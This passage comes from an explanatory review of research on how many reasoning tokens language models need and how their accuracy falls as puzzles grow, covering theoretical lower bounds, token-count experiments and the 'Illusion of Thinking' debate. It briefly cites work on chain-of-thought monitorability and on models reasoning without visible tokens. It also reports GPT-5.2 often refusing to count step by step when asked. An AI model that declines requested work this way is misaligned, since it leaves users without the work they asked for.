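The last column of the table applies to a restricted version of BAPO, which Tomlinson and colleagues introduced after they found a loophole in the original. If the input appears twice in a row, at least one side of any cut contains a complete copy. Since computation on each side is unlimited, that side can work out the answer, and one bit is enough to send it across. A machine could write out a second copy of the input and then answer, solving every yes-or-no problem with n + 1 tokens, even problems that no computer can solve. The restricted version closes the loophole by requiring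 that the same kind of limited machine be able to compute the summary. The lower bounds hold for both versions because any limit on the more powerful machine also applies to the weaker one.

### What GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did

Tomlinson and colleagues gave these problems to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, and to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used six sizes from 5 to 101, with 500 instances of each problem at each size, split evenly between yes and no answers. The majority strings had as close to equal numbers of 0s and 1s as possible, so that changing a single bit could change the answer.

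With reasoning off, GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to chance as the instances grew. Turning reasoning on made it nearly perfect at every effort setting, with the number of reasoning tokens growing roughly in proportion to the instance size n. Gemini used far more tokens. At size 101, it wrote 8,000 to 9,000 on majority and on triplet matching, or more than 80 per item. Its accuracy on majority still dropped to about 75% on the longer strings.

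In one experiment to test the effect of less reasoning, GPT-5.2's internal reasoning was switched off and the model was told to work through each problem in its visible answer, using exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. The two shorter lengths recovered only part of the lost accuracy. On triplet matching and reachability, 200 words were enough for nearly perfect accuracy at size 101, which is about two words per item. The method worked badly on majority, where GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step or went straight to a wrong total.

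Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect at two BAPO-easy tasks, finding the largest number in a list and checking whether two bit strings were equal. With reasoning on, its token use on these tasks levelled off as the inputs grew. On another BAPO-easy task, finding the rightmost even number in a list, its token use kept rising but stayed far below the level on the hard problems. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that real models don't keep track of positions as well as a BAPO does.

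The linear growth fits the bounds but is weak evidence for them, since the model may have used more tokens than it needed. The word limits are a better test, because accuracy falls when the model writes less.

A larger gap in the theory is that no theorem connects BAPO to transformers, as Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) point out in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. The small transformers they trained on majority learned to solve it in a single pass. Some trained on strings of at most 32 bits still worked on strings of 256. Ordinary attention can average over the whole input, and the average of the bits shows whether most of them are 1s. BAPO leaves this ability out, so its linear bound for majority does not hold for all transformers.

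Large pretrained models without reasoning still failed the majority task on long strings. Altabaa and colleagues tested them on 17 tasks. The models failed all six BAPO-hard tasks but also nine of the 11 BAPO-easy ones, so the theory was little help in predicting which tasks they could do.

### Bounds for hard attention

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, worked with a machine that looks more like the real network. It is a transformer with a fixed number of layers, except that each attention head reads only the single position with the highest score. This is called unique hard attention. They proved lower bounds for four problems:

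- **Parity** of n bits needs a chain that grows at least in proportion to n. Writing down after each bit whether the count so far is even or odd achieves this.
- **Multiplication** of two n-digit binary numbers also needs a chain proportional to n, even if the only output is a digit from the middle of the product. About n log n tokens are enough for the whole product.
- **The median** of n numbers needs a chain proportional to n. Listing the smaller half of the numbers in order is enough.
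- **Reachability** needs a chain proportional to the number of links times the number of digits in a point's label, which is about the length of the written input. A systematic search achieves this.

The proofs fix some of the input symbols so that every head attends to them. Each token in the chain then depends on only a limited number of the remaining symbols, and fixing those determines the token. If the chain grows more slowly than n, this determines the whole chain and the answer while most of the input is still free to change. A chain this short therefore can't compute parity, because changing any one bit changes the answer. The argument doesn't rule out a task such as checking whether all the bits are 1s, because a single 0 determines the answer and one attention head can find it without any chain.

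Unlike many of the circuit results, these bounds don't depend on an unproved conjecture. They also show that a transformer with hard attention either recognizes a regular language with no chain of thought or needs one that grows at least in proportion to n.

Computing the parity of an n-bit string takes no reasoning tokens in the BAPO model but about n with hard attention. No proof can establish which of the two better describes a particular commercial language model. For parity, the evidence favours the hard-attention bound, since ordinary transformers consistently struggle with long strings unless they can write out steps. But Amiri and colleagues note that ordinary attention can in principle solve parity in one pass, so the obstacle may be training.

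They also trained ordinary transformers to compute the parity of strings of up to 500 bits, using chains that kept only every second step, every third step and so on. The models still succeeded with about every third step, but not with many fewer. This shortens the chain by a constant factor, so its length still grows linearly. In a separate test, they measured the chains that two commercial reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, wrote when they answered correctly. The length grew at least linearly on parity, multiplication and the median. DeepSeek-R1 multiplied by the schoolbook method, which takes about n² steps, although a chain of about n log n tokens is possible.

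### Why the bounds stop near n

None of these bounds grows much faster than the length of the input, even for reachability. A transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine with about t tokens, so if a problem needs n² tokens, no Turing machine can solve it in much fewer than n² steps. Proving a quadratic lower bound on the tokens needed for multiplication would therefore also prove a quadratic lower bound on its running time. Complexity theorists have long found it extremely hard to prove lower bounds even slightly above linear for Turing machines with several tapes, including for NP-complete problems, which most of them expect to take far longer. The lack of quadratic token bounds therefore reflects the limits of current proof methods and is not evidence that linear chains are enough.

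In the original version of BAPO, no yes-or-no problem can have a bound above n + 1, because of the loophole. For the restricted version, Tomlinson and colleagues leave open whether any problem needs more than linearly many tokens, and whether reachability needs n². Their simulation of a Turing machine in that version adds a factor of at least n, so a quadratic bound wouldn't automatically imply anything about Turing machines.

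### A floor for a trained model

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for the minimum number of reasoning tokens by testing real models. They gave five models questions from three mathematics datasets, using 31 prompts that asked for different styles and lengths of reasoning, such as "be concise" or "only use numbers or equations". Their token complexity hypothesis is that a model answers a question correctly exactly when its chain of thought reaches a threshold length, which depends on the question and the model. On one question, the threshold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 53 tokens, and all but two of the prompts fit the hypothesis.

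Across models and problem sets, the best threshold for each question correctly sorted 90% to 97% of the answers into right and wrong. These figures overstate the support for the hypothesis, because Lee and colleagues chose each threshold after seeing the answers, and because any question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong fits the rule automatically.

This threshold, called the question's token complexity, is specific to one question and one trained model, unlike the quantity in the proofs. On a set of grade-school problems, the average threshold was about 18 tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 42 for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, although both answered at least 95% of the questions correctly. When the prompt only asked them to think step by step, both wrote 200 tokens or slightly more. A lower bound for transformers in general would be the same for both models, and we could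 not use it to determine their thresholds or how much they actually write.

For a particular trained model, then, a lower bound gives only the minimum number of reasoning tokens required, and only if the model has the limits the proof assumes and must answer every instance correctly. A bound of Ω(n) doesn't give an actual number for a list of 101 items until someone works out the constant. It does support the practical prediction that any fixed limit on reasoning tokens will fail once the inputs are long enough.

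## Do models spend more tokens on problems of higher time complexity?

Lower bounds don't show whether models actually write more on problems that ordinary algorithms take longer to solve. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving five open-weight models their twelve problems, with lists of 10 to 100 items. They told the models to work without code or other tools.

The researchers ranked the problems by the average length of each model's output across all ten sizes, and separately by worst-case time complexity. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If tokens behaved like the steps of an algorithm, the correlation would be close to 1. It ranged from 0.008 for the largest model, Nvidia's Nemotron-253B, to 0.213 for two OpenAI models.

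The averages over all five models show how different the orders are. Here are seven of the twelve problems, from shortest output to longest:

| Problem | Worst-case time | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Four sum: find four numbers that add up to a target | O(n³) | 1,968 |
| Subset sum | O(2ⁿ) | 3,508 |
| Maximum subarray: find the largest sum of neighbouring items | O(n) | 4,411 |
| Sorting | O(n log n) | 5,466 |
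| Longest increasing subsequence | O(n log n) | 7,907 |
| Four sum closest: find the four numbers whose sum is nearest a target | O(n³) | 10,926 |
| Knapsack: choose the most valuable items within a weight limit W | O(nW) | 12,421 |

Subset sum is NP-hard, yet the models used fewer tokens on it than on maximum subarray, which a program can solve in one pass through the list. The two versions of four sum have the same time bound, but the models used more than five times as many tokens on the second. On lists of 80 items, Nemotron-253B also needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy on sorting than on subset sum.

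### Easy instances and long answers

Time complexity describes the hardest instance of each size. These models worked on randomly generated lists, which make some of the problems easy. A list of 100 numbers contains about 3.9 million sets of four. In Wu and colleagues' sample instance of four sum, every number is below 100, so any four add up to less than 400 and a typical target has thousands of solutions. A model can pick four numbers, see how far off the sum is and swap one or two of them. In the "closest" version, the prompt tells the model that no set hits the target exactly. A model that has found a near miss can't easily tell whether a closer one exists, which may be why it keeps searching.

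Subset sum is NP-hard only because its numbers may have many digits. When they are small, a program can go through the list once while keeping a table of every sum it can make so far. The number of steps is about n multiplied by the target. For 100 numbers below 100, that is at most a million steps, or n³. In the sample instance for subset sum, the target is the sum of all five numbers, so the answer is the whole list. The labels are also inconsistent, because Wu and colleagues rank subset sum by its exponential bound but knapsack, which is also NP-hard, by the running time of a table method.

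Sorting, by contrast, requires an answer that contains every item on the list, and one misplaced item makes the whole answer wrong. Wu and colleagues think this explains why models spend so many tokens on sorting. Writing out the sorted list once can't account for much of the total, since 100 short numbers and their commas take roughly 200 tokens. The models probably copy partly sorted lists repeatedly as they work.

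With a limit of 16,000 tokens, a problem that needs 20,000 looks the same in this experiment as one the model could never solve. If the limit also applied to the recorded lengths, many knapsack chains on long lists probably reached it, because the average length for knapsack is high.

The sample of twelve problems is also small. Two unrelated rankings of twelve items often have a correlation of 0.2 or more, positive or negative, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate relationship across a wider set of problems. It does show that a problem's complexity class is a poor guide to how much these models write on short, random lists. Worst-case bounds would also be an unreliable guide to how long ordinary programs take on the same lists.

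### A measure based on accuracy

Wu and colleagues propose replacing time complexity with a measure they call LLM Complexity. They plot a model's accuracy on a problem against its token budget, from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens on a logarithmic scale. The problem's score is one minus the fraction of the plot's area that lies under the curve. A problem the model always solves with 1,000 tokens scores 0, and one it never solves within 16,000 scores 1.

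Suppose a model gets these results on lists of one size:

| Token budget | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% | 20% | 60% | 80% | 80% |

On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget has the same width. Accuracy averages 10%, 40%, 70% and 80% over the four doublings, and the mean of these is 50%, so the LLM Complexity is 0.5. On an ordinary scale, the last doubling would take up more than half the width of the plot.

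A second problem, on which the model scores 50% at every token budget, would also have an LLM Complexity of 0.5, even though extra tokens raise accuracy to 80% on the first problem. The measure therefore can't replace the token budget required to reach a given accuracy. For 80% accuracy, that budget is 8,000 tokens on the first problem and undefined on the second.

The main advantage of LLM Complexity is supposed to be that different models agree on it. Wu and colleagues ranked all 120 combinations of problem and size for each model, then compared the rankings for every pair of models. The average Spearman correlation was 0.834 for LLM Complexity and 0.836 for output length. Kendall's rank correlation was slightly higher for LLM Complexity, at 0.664 against 0.650. So on these problems, counting tokens produces a ranking that models agree on just as well. Some of the agreement may come from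 long lists being harder than short ones for every model.

The new measure, LLM Complexity, stays more consistent across models than length does when the prompt changes. When the researchers told the models not to explain their reasoning, the average correlation between models fell to 0.618 for length but was 0.905 for LLM Complexity. On nine practical tasks about airline baggage fees, basketball transactions and tax rules, the average correlation was 0.697 for length and 0.941 for LLM Complexity. A model's wordiness affects the length of its responses more than its accuracy at a given budget.

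LLM Complexity is still only weakly related to time complexity, with an average correlation of 0.28 over the four models for which Wu and colleagues report one. Its correlation with the length of the correct answer is higher, at 0.60. On 200 mathematics problems, LLM Complexity has almost no correlation with labels meant to reflect how hard people find them. The models share an order of difficulty that a theory could try to explain, but neither time complexity nor those labels reproduce that order.

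### One puzzle at many sizes

Averaging over problem sizes hides growth, which is what complexity theory describes. Estermann and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity*, measured growth on a single puzzle, Tents. The player places a tent next to each tree on a grid so that no two tents touch and every row and column contains the number of tents given at its edge. The researchers used the puzzle generator's easy setting and took the number of cells as the problem size. They cite a solver whose running time is proportional to that number.

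On the puzzles that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini solved, the number of tokens rose roughly linearly with the number of cells. The two slopes were similar, although R1 used more tokens at every size. But o3-mini's slope got steeper as its reasoning effort was raised from low to medium to high. The high setting let it solve grids of up to 10 by 10, but also made it use more tokens on small puzzles it could already solve. So the puzzle and the model's weights don't determine the slope by themselves.

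None of the four models tested solved a puzzle with more than 100 cells. o3-mini's token use peaked around that size and fell on larger puzzles, but the other models showed no such decline. These are early reasoning models, so we can infer little about current ones from this limit. The straight line also covers a short range, over which linear growth would be hard to distinguish from n log n.

### Mazes unlike the training mazes

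With Tents, it is unclear which algorithm the models follow, if any. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a network on a known algorithm, A* search. A* finds a short route through a maze by repeatedly extending the most promising path, judged by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left. The researchers ran A* on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells and logged every operation. They then trained a network of about 380 million parameters, from random weights, to write the log followed by the route. If the network ran A* faithfully, its chain would be as long as the real log on any maze.

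On 1,000 new mazes from the same generator, the network found a correct route 80% of the time, and its chains were longer on mazes where A* needed more operations. This relationship disappeared on mazes from a generator that builds a different kind of layout. On 100 grids with no walls, the network found a valid route only five times, and on some of the easiest grids it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

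Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of a chain depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation it needs. They compare kinds of maze without measuring that distance, so their conclusion is less precise than it sounds. They also trained their network on only one type of maze and only by imitation, whereas large models learn from far more varied text and then from rewards for correct answers. Palod and colleagues reply that such rewards usually depend only on the final answer, so nothing forces the length of the chain to match the difficulty. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that the two fail to match in large models. The experiment does show that a network can learn to produce text that looks like an algorithm's log without running the algorithm on unfamiliar inputs.

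### Why both results can be true

Token use can grow steadily with input size within one problem without following time complexity across problems. On a familiar problem, a model can keep using the same method as the input grows, so a longer input means more steps to write down. That would explain the lines for Tents, and those for GPT-5.2 on majority and reachability. But the method and the number of tokens per step both change from one problem to another.

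Suppose a model needs 50n tokens for one problem and n²/10 for another, where n is the length of the list. The second token count grows faster, but the first is higher for every list shorter than 500 items. An experiment on lists of 10 to 100 items would rank the two problems in the wrong order, even though each token count follows its growth rate exactly. A fairer test would fit a growth rate to each problem's token counts and compare that with its time complexity. Wu and colleagues' ten sizes would allow a rough version of this test.

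The linear results don't confirm the analogy either. Majority, reachability and easy Tents puzzles can all be solved in time proportional to the length of the input, so a linear rise in tokens could reflect either the running time or just the amount of text to read. To separate the two explanations, we need a problem whose running time grows faster than the input, such as finding the longest common subsequence of two strings. For two strings of n letters, the standard method fills in a table with n² cells. A model that wrote one token per cell would need 10,000 tokens for strings of 100 letters and would exceed the 16,000-token limit beyond about 126 letters. The models averaged 10,505 tokens on this problem across all sizes, so they were writing a great deal even on strings for which the table would be small.

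The maze result suggests that a growth rate measured on familiar instances of a problem may not hold for different kinds of instances of the same problem. Anyone reporting a fitted growth rate therefore needs to describe where the instances came from.

### How much work one token does

Token count is a reasonable measure of computation only if each token represents roughly the same amount of work. One way to check this is to test what models can do without writing any reasoning.

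Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this with questions that chain facts together. A two-hop question might ask for the birth year of a novel's author. The model has to recall the author, then use that to recall the year, before it writes the first token of its answer. A three-hop question adds another link. Greenblatt also added filler, a count from 1 to 300 that doesn't help answer the question.

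| Model | Questions | Correct without filler | Correct with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Two-hop | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Three-hop | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Two-hop | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Three-hop | 5% | 7% |

These models seem to have learned to use the extra working space that filler provides, unlike the models in the early experiment with rows of dots. The Gemini figures are less certain because Google doesn't let users turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, but he sees a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected.

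Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, connects this to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It reports that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Its logarithm is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. draganover's post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence for a strong correlation between perplexity and reasoning without a chain of thought.

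The date of a measurement therefore matters. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's published figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Perplexity then dropped sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2, so a token count from a 2025 model may be far too high for a late-2026 model on the same problem. Perplexity can't yet be used as a general conversion rate between models, because developers split text into tokens differently and test on different data.

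Changes in architecture can also alter how much a model computes between tokens. OpenAI recently made a change that lets its models compute for longer before each reasoning token, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. This would be consistent with outside speculation that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) mentions a different reason that newer models might write less, which is that they make fewer mistakes and so need fewer tokens to recover from them. In that case, a shorter chain would mean less wasted work rather than more computation per token.

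Money isn't a steadier unit either. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2% higher on a test of professional work while writing 22% fewer tokens. All listed prices for Sol, the smaller model, are a quarter of Astra's; a million output tokens cost $10 instead of $40. On a programming test, Sol scored within half a percentage point of Astra for about a fifth of the cost, so it probably used somewhat fewer tokens as well.

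Complexity theory ignores constant-factor differences between computers, and the same approach works for token counts across models, except on small inputs. If a new model does in one token what an old model did in four, a problem that took 40n tokens now takes 10n, and the growth is still linear. On small inputs, however, a model may need no reasoning tokens until the problem is too large for a single forward pass, so fitting a curve across that threshold would give the wrong growth rate.

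Arithmetic operations are a better unit than tokens for comparing models. At two operations per parameter per token, ignoring attention, a 70-billion-parameter model does as much arithmetic for 1,000 tokens as a 7-billion-parameter model does for 10,000. Инк reports that in earlier OpenAI research, a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one, but used more computation overall. Counting operations would reveal that extra computation, provided the developer discloses the model's size and how many times each layer runs per token.

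## How does accuracy change as a problem grows?

Unlike a correct algorithm, a language model can solve a small version of a problem almost every time and still fail on a larger version with the same rules, even with plenty of tokens left.

### Four puzzles of adjustable size

In June 2025, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al.) made this pattern famous. The study tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules.

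| Puzzle | Size (n) | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | Move a stack to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Checkers of each colour | Swap the red and blue checkers in a row by sliding and jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Actors, each with an agent | Cross in a small boat; no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there | 11 crossings for n = 3 |
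| Blocks World | Blocks | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Roughly proportional to n |

The researchers tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. They analyzed 25 attempts per model at each problem size, used a simulator to check every move, and accepted any legal solution, however long. For comparison, they also tested Claude with reasoning switched off and DeepSeek-V3, the counterpart of R1 that doesn't reason at length.

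The results differed across three ranges of puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models were more accurate. On larger ones, both kinds scored close to zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, until accuracy was close to collapse. They then used fewer, although they were mostly far below their token limits. The fall was clearest in o3-mini, as it was on the Tents puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presented the results as proof that even the latest reasoning models can't reason reliably beyond their training distribution.

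### Did the models run out of room?

*Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* criticizes the study for neglecting mundane explanations, such as solutions being too long to fit in the output. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) counted about 10 tokens for each Hanoi move. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens. Thirteen need 8,191 moves, or about 82,000 tokens, so no model with the 64,000-token limit could have written out a solution for more than 12 disks. This criticism was right, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the larger sizes from their results.

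The limit doesn't explain a collapse at eight disks, though. Eight disks need 255 moves, which take about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit. Lawsen argues that models often stop before reaching the limit anyway, and cites an output that broke off its list of moves "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues reply that the lists go wrong long before they end. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40, and with ten disks it came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. A correct list that stopped early would contain no illegal moves. A tendency to avoid long work could still contribute, because a model that writes down moves without tracking the disks will soon make an illegal one.

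*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested whether long outputs cause the failures. It asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. With ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, the model still broke down at around eight. When two copies of the model took turns, they started to struggle at four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without progress. So long outputs are not the main cause, although a solution in short pieces still needs every move to be right.

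Randomness in choosing tokens isn't the main cause either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most likely token, it collapsed at eight disks. With the usual randomness, it solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

They also put a correct algorithm for Tower of Hanoi and for Checker Jumping in the prompt. The models failed at about the same sizes as before, which suggests they had trouble carrying out the steps. A list of moves alone doesn't show whether a model chose the wrong move or lost track of the pieces. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy for the same two puzzles and has them write out the position after every move, so an evaluator can tell these errors apart.

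Lawsen instead asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. The result shows that the models know the algorithm, but not how their accuracy changes with size, because the same program works for 3 disks or 30 and the model never has to carry out the moves itself.

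### When a larger puzzle is easier

The Apple study's other major error was counting models as failing at River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. The researchers used a three-seat boat for six or more pairs, but Lawsen pointed out that no solution exists with that boat beyond five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases but kept their conclusion, because most of their models had already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

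The results are quite different when the test includes only solvable puzzles. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a two-seat boat, the setting in which the Apple study's models had mostly failed at three pairs. With a four-seat boat, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs. It failed most often, and used the most tokens, on puzzles with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat.

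The four-seat version is easy because one routine solves it at any size. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Every actor is always with their own agent, so no search is needed. With 100 pairs, the routine takes 197 crossings. It doesn't work with five pairs and three seats, where far fewer sequences are safe.

This supports Lawsen's argument that the length of a solution is a poor measure of its difficulty. Each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule, so a long solution takes many steps but no search. In Blocks World, finding the shortest solution is NP-hard, and the Apple prompt asked for the shortest one even though the simulator accepted any solution. Shojaee and colleagues accept part of this argument and now compare sizes only within a puzzle. Claude was nearly perfect on Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, yet failed on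 the River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 crossings. They suggest that models may have seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training because these are rare on the web, but they did not test this.

The logical-formula problem shows even more clearly that difficulty can depend on something other than size. In its standard version, 3-SAT, a formula consists of true-or-false variables and clauses, each of which rules out one of the eight possible combinations of values for three variables. When there are few clauses per variable, most formulas have many solutions, so one is easy to find, and when there are many, contradictions soon appear. The hardest random formulas are in between, at about 4.267 clauses per variable, where a large formula is as likely to have a solution as not.

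Ten variables have 1,024 possible assignments of true and false, and each random clause rules out, on average, an eighth of those remaining. A ten-variable formula therefore has an average of about 71 solutions with 20 clauses, about three with 43, and about 0.02 with 80.

In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo and five other models on about 6,000 such formulas with up to ten variables. GPT-4 had to find a solution or report that none existed. Its accuracy fell to about 10% near the critical ratio, where ordinary solving programs also take longest, and was much higher on both sides of it. The other models did badly at high ratios as well as near the critical one. For formulas that had solutions, GPT-4 did better when a larger share of the possible assignments satisfied them. These models are old, so the 10% figure is not evidence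 of how current ones perform. But because accuracy can also depend on the ratio, a plot of accuracy against the number of variables would be hard to interpret.

High scores away from the peak can also mislead. Nearly all formulas with few clauses have a solution and nearly all with many clauses have none, so a model asked only for a yes or no could do well by counting clauses. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) examines whether accuracy and similar scores can measure reasoning on these formulas.

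### Newer models, with and without code

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) nearly repeated the Apple study on newer models. It used nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing, 3-SAT and Sudoku, at five or six levels of difficulty. The six models, which included GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, had to give the full solution themselves.

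Average accuracy was high at level 1 and fell most steeply between levels 3 and 4. GPT-5 Pro did best, solving about 80% of all tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro solved over 70%. But models failed at different levels on different puzzles. GPT-5 Pro solved logical formulas up to level 6 but failed the Tower of Hanoi at level 4, where only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve a Rubik's Cube at level 6, although it failed early on several other puzzles.

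Some of these failures may have little to do with problem size. Any answer in the wrong format counted as a failure, which could help explain why no model got past level 1 in Sudoku. The researchers also defined level 5 in advance as beyond what reasoning models can typically do, so the low scores there partly reflect how they set the levels. The newest models they tested date from 2025, several releases before GPT-6.2 Astra.

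Letting a model run code changes the result much more than these details do. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on a task that gets deeper one step at a time. At depth 127, the larger model often needed only one program run. In another test, the models solved the task at depth 31 with code, and then the researchers stopped them from running it. Both models scored below 1% at depth 32, even though the working program and its output remained in context and they could revise their answers three times.

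Hazra and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4 did considerably better when it only had to translate a 3-SAT problem into input for an ordinary solver. Shojaee and colleagues defend leaving tools out on the grounds that they wanted to study the model's own reasoning and that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. That is reasonable for their purpose, but their collapse points don't apply to a system that can run code. In such a system, an ordinary program does the work that grows with the puzzle, and complexity analysis already covers that program. The model still has to write the program correctly, but for Hanoi the same program works at every size.

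### Is the drop really sudden?

An abrupt drop in accuracy is weak evidence that a model isn't following an algorithm. Utsho and colleagues expect genuine algorithmic reasoning to get worse gradually and pattern matching to fail abruptly, but how abrupt a drop looks depends on how problem size is measured. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of Hanoi moves, so even a small, constant error rate per move produces a steep fall when accuracy is plotted against the number of disks. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven and 0.6% with nine.

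A constant error rate doesn't fit all the Apple results either. If the rate were constant, the first mistake would come at roughly the same move regardless of the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, so something besides solution length seems to have affected when it failed.

The same question about the axis applies to logic problems. In *Logical Phase Transitions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored each problem's complexity using a weighted count of logical operators such as "and", "not" and "for all", plus a term for the number of reasoning steps. They tested 16 models, from small open-weight ones to DeepSeek V3.1. As the score rose, accuracy stayed fairly stable over some ranges, fell sharply in one or two places, and ended near one third, the level of random guessing. Asking the 7-billion-parameter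 Qwen2.5 for a chain of thought raised its accuracy at nearly every score, but the decline began at the same point.

Zhang and colleagues compare these drops to water freezing. In random 3-SAT, "phase transition" has a more exact meaning, which is that the change from almost always solvable to almost never solvable happens over a narrower range of clause-to-variable ratios as the number of variables grows. Zhang and colleagues do not show this narrowing. They also take the square root of their score because this gave the strongest correlation with accuracy, but rescaling the score changes how steep each drop looks. Without the square root, the correlation was −0.39 for the full score and −0.37 for the number of reasoning steps alone, so counting operators added little.

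*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of steps directly in three tasks: tracking a 3 × 3 grid through rotations and swaps, updating seven variables, and working out alliances and rivalries among ten agents. Each task had ten lengths, from 5 to 50 steps, and each of five models made 40 attempts at each length, for a total of 6,000 trials. The models were not specialized reasoning models and had no tools.

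They fitted each model's results on each task with the curve pᴺ, where N is the number of steps and p is the estimated chance of getting one step right. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, p was 0.929 on the grid and 0.987 on the variables. These are the accuracies that the two curves give, next to the measured ones:

| Steps | Grid, curve | Grid, measured | Variables, curve | Variables, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
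| 5 | 69% | 58% | 94% | 98% |
| 10 | 48% | 25% | 88% | 90% |
| 20 | 23% | 8% | 77% | 68% |
| 30 | 11% | 10% | 68% | 58% |
| 50 | 3% | 10% | 52% | 55% |

The curve fits accuracy on the variables task well. On the grid task, accuracy falls much faster than the curve at first and then levels off at around 10%. Chapra and colleagues report that the curve explains more than 90% of the variation in accuracy on both tasks, but in their published accuracies for Claude on the grid, it explains only about a quarter. DeepSeek's model scored 38% on the variables task at 5 steps, where its curve gives 79%, and 53% at 20 steps. With 40 attempts per point, chance could explain the rise from 38% to 53%, but not the 41-point gap between the score and the curve at 5 steps.

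Nearly every model failed the alliances task almost every time, and only 47 of 2,000 attempts succeeded. Claude scored 35% at 5 steps and 5% at 10. At 15 steps, it solved none of 20 instances, whether or not it had to restate every agent's beliefs after each step. Numbering each agent's position in the answer format raised its score to 20%. A small change in wording can therefore change the number of steps at which a model fails.

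Accuracy usually falls as the number of dependent steps grows, but the curves don't share a formula. Some follow a constant error rate, some drop faster and then flatten, and those for River Crossing and 3-SAT don't fall steadily with size. To compare curves fairly, researchers need to vary one source of difficulty at a time. *seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) provides a benchmark for this, with separate controls for the number of actions, the amount of backtracking and the amount of irrelevant information.

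### Does one model's threshold predict the next?

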